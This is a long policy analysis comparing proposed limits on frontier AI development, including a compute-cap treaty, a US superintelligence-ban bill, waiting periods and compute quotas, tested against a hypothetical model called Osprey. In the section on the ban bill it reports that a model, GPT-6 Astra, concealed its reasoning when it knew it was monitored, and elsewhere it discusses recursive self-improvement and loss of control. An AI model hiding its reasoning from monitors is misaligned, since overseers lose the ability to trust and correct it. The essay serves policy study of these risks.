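Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested this argument in August 2026 as a fellow at MIRI, whose views may differ from his. He collected published results on four benchmarks and grouped them by each model's training compute and token use. Scores rose as models used more tokens, but the gains shrank and eventually stopped. At any given token budget, models with more training compute scored higher.

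On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed around 111,300 inference tokens to score 70%. Models trained with a tenth as much compute, about 10²⁴ FLOP, needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla reports the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but his token counts give about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within the 10- to 100-fold increase that earlier researchers had estimated.

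The exchange rate also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of acting as a customer-service agent.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a training cap still limits what a model can do, though the effective limit is looser than the stated one. That seems right for exam questions, which make up most of his data. But AISI found that all ten models in its cyberattack tests were still improving at 50 million tokens, so performance may plateau much later on the tasks that matter most for safety. His data also don't cover making repeated attempts and keeping the best one, a method that an attacker who can check whether a break-in worked would use.

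Ord's second argument is harder to answer. A developer could let a model think at great length about many problems, keep its best answers and train a new model of the same size on them. The new model would learn to give such answers quickly, and the developer could then repeat the process. Every training run might stay under the cap while the models kept improving.

Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe whether companies do this, but he found that it is becoming much cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Other ways of averaging gave factors from 27 to 32,000, so the figure is very rough. Developers also increasingly train smaller models on more text, which makes each answer cheaper to produce.

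The treaty has a defence against this. It defines the methods used to create frontier models to include ways of generating data, so the technical body could leave this one off its list of approved techniques. Inspectors could then stop anyone who used it in a run above 10²² FLOP. Nobody has to declare anything about smaller runs, although repeating them might achieve less.

These weaknesses add to one another. If algorithms improve for two more years at the usual rate, developers accept the extra cost of inference, and the two effects multiply, a legal model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today, at least on exam-style questions. The treaty's defenders can answer that the research ban is supposed to prevent the first gain, and that the coalition can lower the cap to offset the second. The cap is therefore useful, but only as part of a treaty whose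 other parts are harder to enforce.

Models that already exist pose a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to come before anyone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI development. Once such a model existed, they wrote, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. In November 2025, they believed their draft was technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. A year later, METR attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI.

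If that counts as substantial automation, a treaty signed now would need firm limits on how companies use their existing models. The research ban would make it illegal to use those models to develop stronger ones, but inspectors would have to tell forbidden inference from permitted inference. An auditor enforcing the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would have the same difficulty telling AI research from ordinary programming, but the treaty's inspectors would have to do it in every country with a large data centre.

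### Who could change or end the treaty

The US and China would be the first members of an executive council that would make decisions by consensus. Each country could also veto the technical body's decisions. Either could therefore block the other from raising the cap.

This makes it difficult for either country to loosen the treaty alone, but equally difficult to tighten it. If algorithms improved and the technical body wanted to lower the cap to 3 × 10²³, a country with a promising project just below 10²⁴ could block the change. A cap that fell automatically each year unless both countries agreed to hold it steady would handle this better.

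The treaty is supposed to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- researchers have solved problems in AI alignment (making a system pursue the aims its developers intend) successfully for years
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models
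- a cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to do the development.

Governments could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. The conditions are sensible, but none sets a numerical threshold or names who would judge whether it had been met. So in practice the council would decide, and either of the two superpowers could prolong the halt indefinitely.

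One objection to such a long halt is that AI systems might soon do the alignment research themselves, in which case a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues think this could work but consider it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones would be more dangerous if they had aims of their own. Another objection is that tracking chips and researchers gives governments tools for oppression. Scher and colleagues accept that risk, but answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence.

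They also admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist yet, so they have drafted a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building between countries and introduces the full caps later.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI.

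The definition of superintelligence changed between those two dates. The first version included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level, according to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human abilities across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system that could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

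The change matters because a model that matches people across a broad range of tasks may already be on sale. The later wording leaves more room for such models, but it is still unclear which humans a model must exceed to be covered. A model could easily outperform the average person in most fields but fall short of the best specialist in each of them.

The second test resembles the one in the MIRI treaty, which defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No regulator could safely run an experiment to find out whether a model meets either test. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by treating any unauthorised development above their limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Prosecutors would have to prove the size of a training run, which is much easier than proving what the model could do.

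Sanders and Casar's bill relies more on early signs of superintelligence. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Casar also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

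The list of early signs may be the most important part of the bill, because it could stop a company before anyone had to argue about superintelligence. Read literally, it covers a lot. GPT-6 Astra has shown signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew people were monitoring it, which could count as deceiving humans. The proposed agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to keep such a model by removing the fault. It is not yet known whether developers can reliably remove a tendency to deceive.

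The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then submit plans before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or shut it down, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

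This release condition is easier to check than OpenAI's confidence in its own safeguards, since anyone can see whether a department has published its rules. But it depends on what officials have done, not on whether the models have become safer. A government could publish weak rules within weeks to end the pause, or delay the rules for years to prolong it. The sponsors' summary gives no deadline, and no compute level or test score for deciding which models are advanced enough to pause, although Casar has said that the bill would not affect all AI systems.

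A person who violates the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that this would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who act recklessly. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, would force it to dissolve, cancel its charter and stop doing business for good. It could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation.

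Such penalties would probably deter executives, but prosecutors and judges might hesitate to use them when the definition is so open to argument. Dissolving a company also doesn't remove its models, so the bill has the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That might be very difficult if the system could overthrow a government. A ban like this therefore has to work before training is finished, and the bill's best way to ensure that is the requirement to submit plans in advance.

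The ban would apply only in the US, although the bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a domestic pause without such an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They thought that if China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might catch up within a couple of years. By those estimates, a pause lasting as long as it takes to set up a federal department could use up most of the US lead. Sanders and Casar could reply that a lead in building something nobody can control isn't worth protecting.

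Several current employees of AI companies support the bill, but it remains in committee, and the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence

The bill sets no conditions for lifting its permanent ban. Congress could repeal the ban, as it can any ordinary law, but the bill doesn't specify what evidence should persuade it to. The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people had signed by late 2025, sets two conditions: a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for going ahead. A March draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), which would halt the construction of new AI data centres, quotes both.

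The wording rules out lifting the ban before both conditions are met, but it doesn't oblige a government to lift the ban once they are.

A scientific consensus clearly doesn't exist now. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. It is harder to say what would count as a consensus. A government could appoint a panel and require, say, nine in ten members to put the chance of catastrophe below one in a thousand, but it would have to decide who belongs on the panel. Researchers at AI companies may profit from a favourable answer, but they know the most about the systems, and a panel without them might miss important evidence.

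The panel's members would also need a specific plan to assess. Agreement that superintelligence could be safe in principle wouldn't be enough, because "it will be done safely" is a prediction about a particular project. They would want to know who was building it, by what method and under whose supervision. The MIRI conditions are more useful because they require years of success with weaker systems and a monitored project that the panel could examine.

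Even then, nobody could test the finished system in advance. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. If they are right, success with weaker systems wouldn't fully show that a stronger one is safe, and careful scientists might never agree that it is. People who want superintelligence soon will see requiring consensus as a hidden permanent ban. Supporters of the Statement can answer that a project shouldn't go ahead if scientists can't tell whether it will kill everyone.

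Public support is easier to measure but also easier to influence. A government could measure it through opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in the legislature, and the results might differ. Poll results depend on wording, and the word "superintelligence" has recently become less clear. Common Dreams reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that US government documents would now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An American who tells a pollster that she supports super intelligence might therefore mean existing AI, such as her phone's voice assistant. A fair question would have to describe the system and state the panel's estimate of the risk, so the scientists would have to finish that estimate before the public was asked.

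The Statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree. A superintelligence built in California could affect people in Nigeria and Indonesia as much as Americans, but only Americans could vote in a US referendum. A vote in the United Nations General Assembly would include the other countries' governments, though some governments don't represent their citizens well. There is no established way to ask the whole world for permission. The nearest practical substitute might be a treaty that each country ratifies by its own procedures and that requires a large majority of members to agree before the ban ends.

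Public support can also change. In most areas of policy a government can respond by reversing its decision, but it might not be able to reverse a decision to allow superintelligence. A narrow majority in a single vote would therefore be a poor test, and a government that took the condition seriously could require large majorities in two votes several years apart.

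## One model measured against every bar

The proposals are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose a US company finishes training a model called Osprey on 1 January 2027, using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Osprey can do much of the company's AI research, though people still choose the projects. Testers have found no sign of an imminent catastrophe, and the safeguards against misuse satisfy the company's own policy. The company owns 500,000 H100 chips and used 100,000 of them to train Osprey. Running at half their top speed, those chips took about 117 days, so training began in early September 2026.

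Few of the bars will have legal force on that date. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that US legislation on AI has largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. The table shows what each bar would mean for Osprey if it were the only one in force. For the hypothetical 1% evaluation ratio from earlier, the table also assumes that the company can't release the model until it has done the testing.

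| Bar | Quantity measured | Level | Judge | Consequence for Osprey | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies | Capability | Set by each company | The company | Depends on which company built it | The company finds its safeguards adequate |
| Evaluation ratio | Compute used for testing | 1% of training compute | A regulator | No release until testing is done | Testing is done |
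| Customers-only pause | Share of compute serving customers | 100% | Auditors | No training or internal use; sale allowed | Other limits are ready |
| Compute quotas | Shares of compute | 70% customers, 25% safety | Auditors | All uses allowed; 5% of compute left for capability work | None; government adjusts the shares |
| Nine-month rule | Time since training | 9 months | Auditors | No AI research until 1 October | Time passes |
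| Risk ceiling | Chance of AI takeover | 1% a month (example) | Independent assessors | Depends on their estimate | Estimate falls to the ceiling |
| Anthropic's trial rule | Time since training | 14 days | Anthropic | No capability research until 15 January | Time passes |
| Amodei's waiting period | Time since training | 60 to 90 days | A qualified agency | No capability research until 2 March to 1 April | Time passes, unless the agency extends it |
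| Amodei's safety standards | Capability and safeguards | For the agency to set | A qualified agency | Unknown until the agency sets them | Proof of better safety |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Perplexity and other evaluations | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown | Proof of sufficient safeguards |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of mass harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Commerce Secretary | All uses allowed unless the Secretary finds such a risk | Criteria in the order, end of the risk, or expiry |
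| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of mass harm | Same | Federal judge | All uses allowed unless the judge finds such a risk | Not reported |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | "Serious" | European Commission | Extra duties; sale allowed unless the Commission objects | No fixed criteria |
| MIRI cap | Training compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition's technical body | Training prohibited | Several conditions, none with a number |
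| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ability compared with humans, and early signs of superintelligence | Above humans in most domains | A new federal department | No advanced development during the pause | For the pause, a working department with rules; for the ban, none |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Whether a project would build superintelligence | No test given | Not stated | None, unless Osprey counts as superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |

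### What the company may do with Osprey

The waiting periods don't restrict Osprey's training or sale. The company could sell the model on 1 January and use it the same day for anything except AI research. The dates hold only if everyone agrees when training ended. If the company kept adjusting Osprey until 1 February and this legally counted as training, Osprey could start helping to build its successor on 15 February under the 14-day rule, between 2 April and 2 May under Amodei's, and on 1 November under the nine-month rule.

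Frequent new versions would complicate this further. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If a company finished training models that often, a 60-day rule would keep several waiting at any time, and its researchers would be working with a model about two months old.

The quotas don't restrict Osprey directly, but they leave its owner only 25,000 chips for capability work. Another training run of the same size would take about 468 days using all of those chips. A successor begun on New Year's Day 2027 would be ready in mid-April 2028, or somewhat earlier if the company bought more chips. Osprey could help from the first day, but the AI Futures Project counts experiments and running AI researchers towards the same 5% limit, so chips running Osprey as a researcher would not be available to train its successor.

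Osprey used 500 times the training compute that the MIRI cap allows, and its training run would have broken the treaty within six hours. If the treaty instead took effect on 2 January, after Osprey was finished, customers could keep using the model, but the company could give it no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training, 0.02% of what it had already used, and could not use it for research on stronger AI.

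Under a customers-only pause beginning on 2 January, the company could only sell Osprey. Its own programmers couldn't use the model, and the rule, read literally, would also stop the company from testing it. A deployment hold under a company's policy instead blocks sales but allows internal use and testing.

The requirements under those policies depend on who built Osprey. If Osprey took Anthropic past its threshold for automated research, Anthropic would have to do extra safety work but wouldn't have to stop development. OpenAI would have to halt further development if it rated the same model Critical for self-improvement.

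Several other bars can't be applied until somebody has examined the model. Suppose the assessors put next month's risk at 0.7% if only customers use Osprey and 1.3% if it also does research. Under the risk ceiling, the company could sell Osprey but would have to make the research safer or do it without Osprey's help. Osprey may well exceed the limits in Amodei's safety standards too, but nobody has set those limits.

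Osprey's research ability wouldn't by itself justify an order under the FRONTIER Act, because the harm has to be deaths, injuries or damage. If the Secretary found an imminent risk and issued a provisional order on 1 January, that order would expire on 15 February. A final order issued on 15 February would run until 16 May, and the Secretary could then renew it.

### The same ability with a tenth of the compute

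Suppose a better algorithm had let the company train an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This tenfold saving is plausible, since it would take about two years if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year.

The FRONTIER Act would no longer apply, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary would lose the emergency power over the model even though it is exactly as dangerous as the original. At the usual rate of progress, a company could match the original Osprey with slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP by about the middle of 2028, so the Act's threshold would have to fall regularly to keep covering such models. The EU's rules would still apply, since the model's training compute is five times their threshold.

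The model is still 50 times over the MIRI cap, so that result doesn't change. The waiting periods don't depend on compute, so their dates stay the same. Company policies and the risk ceiling also depend on what the model can do and how the company uses it. The 1% ratio still allows release after testing, but if the model has as many parameters as the original, the required testing falls from 2.5 trillion tokens to 250 billion.

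The quotas also stay the same, but they constrain the company much less. It still has 25,000 chips for capability work, and it could now repeat the whole training run in about 47 days instead of 468. A fixed share of compute therefore slows a company less as its algorithms improve. This is a good reason to measure capabilities and adjust the shares, as the AI Futures Project's plan would, and it suggests the adjustments would have to be frequent.

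### The same compute without the research ability

In another version, Osprey still takes the full 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and is as good as before at breaking into networks, but is useless for AI research. The waiting periods would still run, at least if the model advanced the frontier in some other way, but the company would lose nothing by waiting. Anthropic's threshold for automated research would no longer matter. The assessors would probably lower their estimate of takeover risk, which might bring the company under the ceiling.

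The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the EU's rules would treat the model much as before, because attacking a power grid doesn't require research ability. OpenAI's thresholds might too, since a model could score well on perplexity without being able to plan an experiment. The other evaluations would have to distinguish models that can do research from those that can't.

The MIRI cap would still forbid the model, and the quotas would still leave its owner 5% of its compute. But the AI Futures Project suggests that the government's capability index might focus on risky abilities such as automating AI research, in which case the company could expect a larger quota. The treaty has no comparable exception for a large model that can't help build a stronger one. Its defenders would answer that nobody knows before training a model whether it will have that ability.

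### How strict each bar is and how easy to check

Which bar is strictest depends on the risk, though the cap is strict on both recursive self-improvement and criminal misuse. The nine-month rule is much stricter than Amodei's waiting period on self-improvement, but neither helps against criminals, because both let the company sell Osprey to the public on New Year's Day. The FRONTIER Act could keep Osprey off the market, but only if the danger looked imminent.

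The company could work out most of the consequences of the cap, the waiting periods and the quotas before it began training, using the planned number of FLOP, the calendar and its stock of chips. Under the risk ceiling or Amodei's safety standards, it might spend hundreds of millions of dollars before learning that it couldn't use the model. That is an argument for bars that leave little room for judgment, but such bars would apply equally to a dangerous Osprey and a harmless one.

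Some bars with clear numbers are harder to check than others. A training run of Osprey's size is hard to hide, but a waiting period requires an auditor to decide which of Osprey's tasks were AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some practice. Under the nine-month rule, auditors would have about 270 days of activity to review, compared with 14 under Anthropic's rule, although they could sample it and use other AI systems to help.

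To check the quotas, auditors might directly measure how the company uses its chips, for instance with devices that tap its network. The AI Futures Project warns that careless measurement could compromise customers' privacy. Auditors who worked inside the company could check the waiting periods as well as the quotas, so the government could set up one inspection system before it decided which bars to adopt. The group recommends preparing such auditors even if the government isn't enforcing anything yet.

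### How much each bar depends on other countries

The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China in raw capability at about 4 to 8 months. On that estimate, a Chinese company would have a model equal to Osprey between 1 May and 1 September 2027, and no US law could stop it from using that model for research immediately. Amodei's waiting period would normally end before 1 May. The nine-month rule would last until 1 October, so the Chinese model might be helping to build its successor before Osprey was allowed to do the same.

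China wouldn't necessarily take the lead, because the US company could keep using older models. The AI Futures Project also believes that much of China's progress comes from imitating US models and using algorithms discovered in the US, so slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too. It would let US companies speed up again if China were about to dominate.

Selling Osprey on 1 January would help Chinese companies, because they could train their own models on its answers. Amodei wants stronger measures against this practice, called distillation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He would also block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop people there from using foreign data centres remotely. His waiting period is short enough to make sense without these measures, but a longer one would depend on them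 much more.

The AI Futures Project would loosen the risk ceiling if China accelerated, and might tighten it if China adopted similar rules. This would keep the US ahead, but Osprey could then fail in January and pass in June without becoming any safer. The FRONTIER Act and the companies' policies depend less on other countries, because keeping a dangerous model away from criminals has some value even if a foreign company is building another.

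Of all the bars, the MIRI cap depends most on foreign cooperation, and it needs that cooperation for as long as the cap is in force. The AI Futures Project warns that a long international halt could leave a large stock of chips that would allow very rapid progress once the agreement ended. If the treaty collapsed, Osprey's owner could use all 500,000 of its chips to train another model as large as Osprey in about 23 days.

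### Which bars can be combined

Waiting periods that start on the same day run at the same time, so the longest one determines when work can start. If a company followed both Anthropic's 14-day rule and Amodei's law, Osprey would start work on its successor between 2 March and 1 April. If the law used Patel's version, the wait wouldn't begin until the company released the model publicly.

A law could also combine limits on speed with limits on capability, as Amodei's outline more or less does. Osprey would then be subject to the wait of 60 to 90 days, and the company would have to meet the safety standards before training anything more capable. Adding the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover the dangers of selling the model, which a waiting period doesn't address.

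The AI Futures Project recommends either the quotas or the nine-month rule, but not both. It doesn't explain why, though one reason may be that, in Gan's model, the quotas alone use up most of the year that China would need to catch up. But the nine-month rule is compatible with a minimum for published safety research. The group thinks a minimum of 5% to 20% would be the most directly useful pilot.

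A customers-only pause can't operate alongside the quotas or the evaluation ratio, because it leaves no compute for safety research or testing. The AI Futures Project would like to allow safety research during the pause if possible, but auditors would then have to distinguish it from capability research. The MIRI cap would make the waiting periods and quotas largely unnecessary, since it would leave no new frontier models to restrict.

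Congress would also have to choose between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, because each makes its own procedure the only way for the federal government to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's November outline, because the draft's ban on suspensions by other federal bodies covers internal use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If an agency extended Osprey's waiting period beyond 1 April, the company could argue that the agency was suspending internal use. Anthropic would have to rewrite that clause before Congress could safely pass the draft and the outline together.

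## Which critics and camps have endorsed which bar

Any of these combinations would need political support, which is easy to overestimate. The heads of three rival laboratories publicly agreed with Amodei's essay of 12 September within hours, but the essay set no waiting period, threshold or cap, so their agreement did not commit them to any of these.

People respond to a proposed safety bar in roughly five ways: they back it, call it too weak, call it too strong, reject bars altogether, or back slowing down without naming a bar. Much of the support in 2026 was for slowing down in general, which is compatible with almost any number, including a very small one.

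### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

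The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter wanted it to be possible to slow AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They didn't specify what level the bar should be, who would judge it, or a release condition. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi considers this vagueness a strength, because people could sign whether or not they thought the time to slow down had come.

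News reports give different totals because people kept signing. There were 1,134 signers on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). There were more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison.

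On the first evening, 546 of the signers worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google or its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Based on staff numbers on LinkedIn, they made up 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of employees, respectively. About 96% of the three companies' employees had not signed, although many may not have seen the letter yet. Senior people were much better represented, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Thezvi thought xAI was the only company conspicuously missing.

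The signers' comments show how little they had agreed on. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as @viemccoy also signed, but promised to fight any attempt to pause forever. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but wanted a plan in case it was. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of whether they would support a specific measure, such as a 90-day waiting period.

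OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI expected that the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future", while Anthropic cited its recent research on recursive self-improvement. The day after publication, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios described the leading companies as converging on the view that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that none of them could risk slowing down alone.

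### What the heads of the laboratories agreed to

Altman was more specific in September. He wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access close to an employee's, TheWrap reports. That was the only one of Amodei's three steps he promised to take that day. Embedded evaluators can help enforce a safety bar but don't set one.

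He also wrote that pacing meant progress would remain rapid but slower than it could be, because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. Amodei's position is close to his, but Amodei thought some useful coordination would need the government's help.

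Pachocki went further than Altman on enforcement. Earlier that month he had called for "extreme caution", voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety frameworks that outside auditors or governments would enforce, according to Business Today's *OpenAI may hit the brakes on AI development, Sam Altman tells staff*.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied to Amodei's post by calling him "right" but committed to nothing. He had endorsed a specific bar in March 2023, when he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Musk founded xAI the same year and was soon training his own models, so his signature is weak evidence of what he would accept now.

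Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through. Google then released four frontier models that autumn. Freedom Bunker reports that Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Neither contradicts what Hassabis wrote, since he never named a speed.

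The same is true of Anthropic. Ten days after Amodei's essay, the company released Claude Opus 5.5. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research. She was right about the essay, but supporting pacing in general commits a company to little. It can keep releasing models every few weeks and still say it is pacing, because nobody has specified a slower rate.

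Mark Zuckerberg dissented, telling the laboratories to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. His position rules out a shared bar but lets each laboratory set its own, and Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would have a few powerful laboratories in one country agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. He opposed exempting them from antitrust law so they could do this. Gomez has an obvious commercial interest, since Cohere competes with those laboratories and would probably have had little say, but his objection holds regardless. OpenAI's November proposal that companies agree on limits among themselves is the kind of arrangement he had warned about.

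### Researchers who want more

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, called the employees' letter "decent by the standards of 2024". He mainly objected that the signers had understated the danger. He noted that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and argued that the authorities would close a bridge immediately if engineers disagreed this way about its safety. He also doubted that better security or oversight could restrain a superintelligent system once recursive self-improvement had properly started. Thezvi thought some of this was too harsh, because fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

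In July, thezvi backed a condition close to a safety bar. He wanted laws on transparency, testing and safety procedures, and any lab that did not meet the requirements would have to stop training frontier models until it did. Before the Hugging Face break-in, he thought it was too early to make everyone slow down for its own sake. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix severe problems with its models' behaviour.

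Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who found Anthropic's 14-day wait inadequate, wants the leading companies to stop without waiting for one another. This position is called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November. Häggström counts thezvi and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, among those who disputed Alexander's argument.

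His own argument is moral, that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever competitors do. Amodei would reply that the competitors would carry on, and less carefully. Their dispute depends on whether a company that stopped would persuade others to stop or merely drop out. Nobody has tried this, and the halts of 2026 were too short and limited to settle the question.

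Other critics accept a legal waiting period but object to its length. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called Amodei's proposed waits "too fast", Common Dreams reports. He thought nothing in the proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. He is probably right about the lower end of the range, since a lag of two or three months achieves little in Gan's model.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object to a different part of the outline, the regulation of models case by case. They argue that this is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies could continue as before "with a stamp of approval". Their objection also counts against the risk ceiling that their own organisation prefers, but not against its quotas or nine-month rule, which apply regardless of how dangerous a particular model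 is judged to be.

Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, called Amodei's November essay "very good" and agreed with many of its proposals, but he doubts that Anthropic will support them. The only federal bill the company has promoted so far is the October draft, which contained almost none of them. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly backs it. Until it does, it is safer to attribute the 60-to-90-day wait to Amodei than to Anthropic.

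### Democrats and Republicans in Congress

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, the strictest measure before Congress. Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator isn't enough. Casar responded to Amodei's second essay on the evening it appeared, 30 November, saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said within a day of the first essay that it "doesn't go nearly far enough", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). He called for a ban on self-improving AI in a video, but for a pause in a written post. Unlike a ban, a pause needs a condition for ending it, and he didn't give one.

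It is also unclear what Khanna would forbid. Amodei points out, in a passage Häggström quotes, that companies have for years used AI to filter training data and make calculations on their chips more efficient. Banning all of that would stop ordinary engineering. Khanna described the danger as AI that improves itself beyond human ability until people lose control. If he wants to ban only that, Amodei partly agrees, since Amodei calls full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company", but they would still have to agree on how much automation to allow.

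Khanna said his most important demand was for liability and criminal penalties when an AI system breaks the law. Amodei has said that regulation should not weaken a company's existing liability, and thezvi strongly agrees, though both think liability alone is not enough. Neither Amodei nor thezvi asked for criminal penalties.

Ted Lieu, another Californian Democrat, asked Amodei whether he would certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, "now and in the future". In July, Lieu and a Texas Republican had introduced the House "kill switch" bill, which would require developers to keep the technical means to slow or shut down a model that posed a catastrophic risk. Van Hollen's demand that OpenAI withdraw GPT-6 Astra came on the same day as Lieu's question.

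Republicans are divided. Jay Obernolte leads the FRONTIER Act, which includes an emergency power to suspend a model. A year earlier, in September 2025, Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a broader bar, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would forbid a company to deploy an advanced AI system unless it took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the US would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session. He was objecting to haste as much as to any particular bar, but he has great influence over which bills reach a vote.

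State legislators have also put pressure on Congress. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### The White House and its allies

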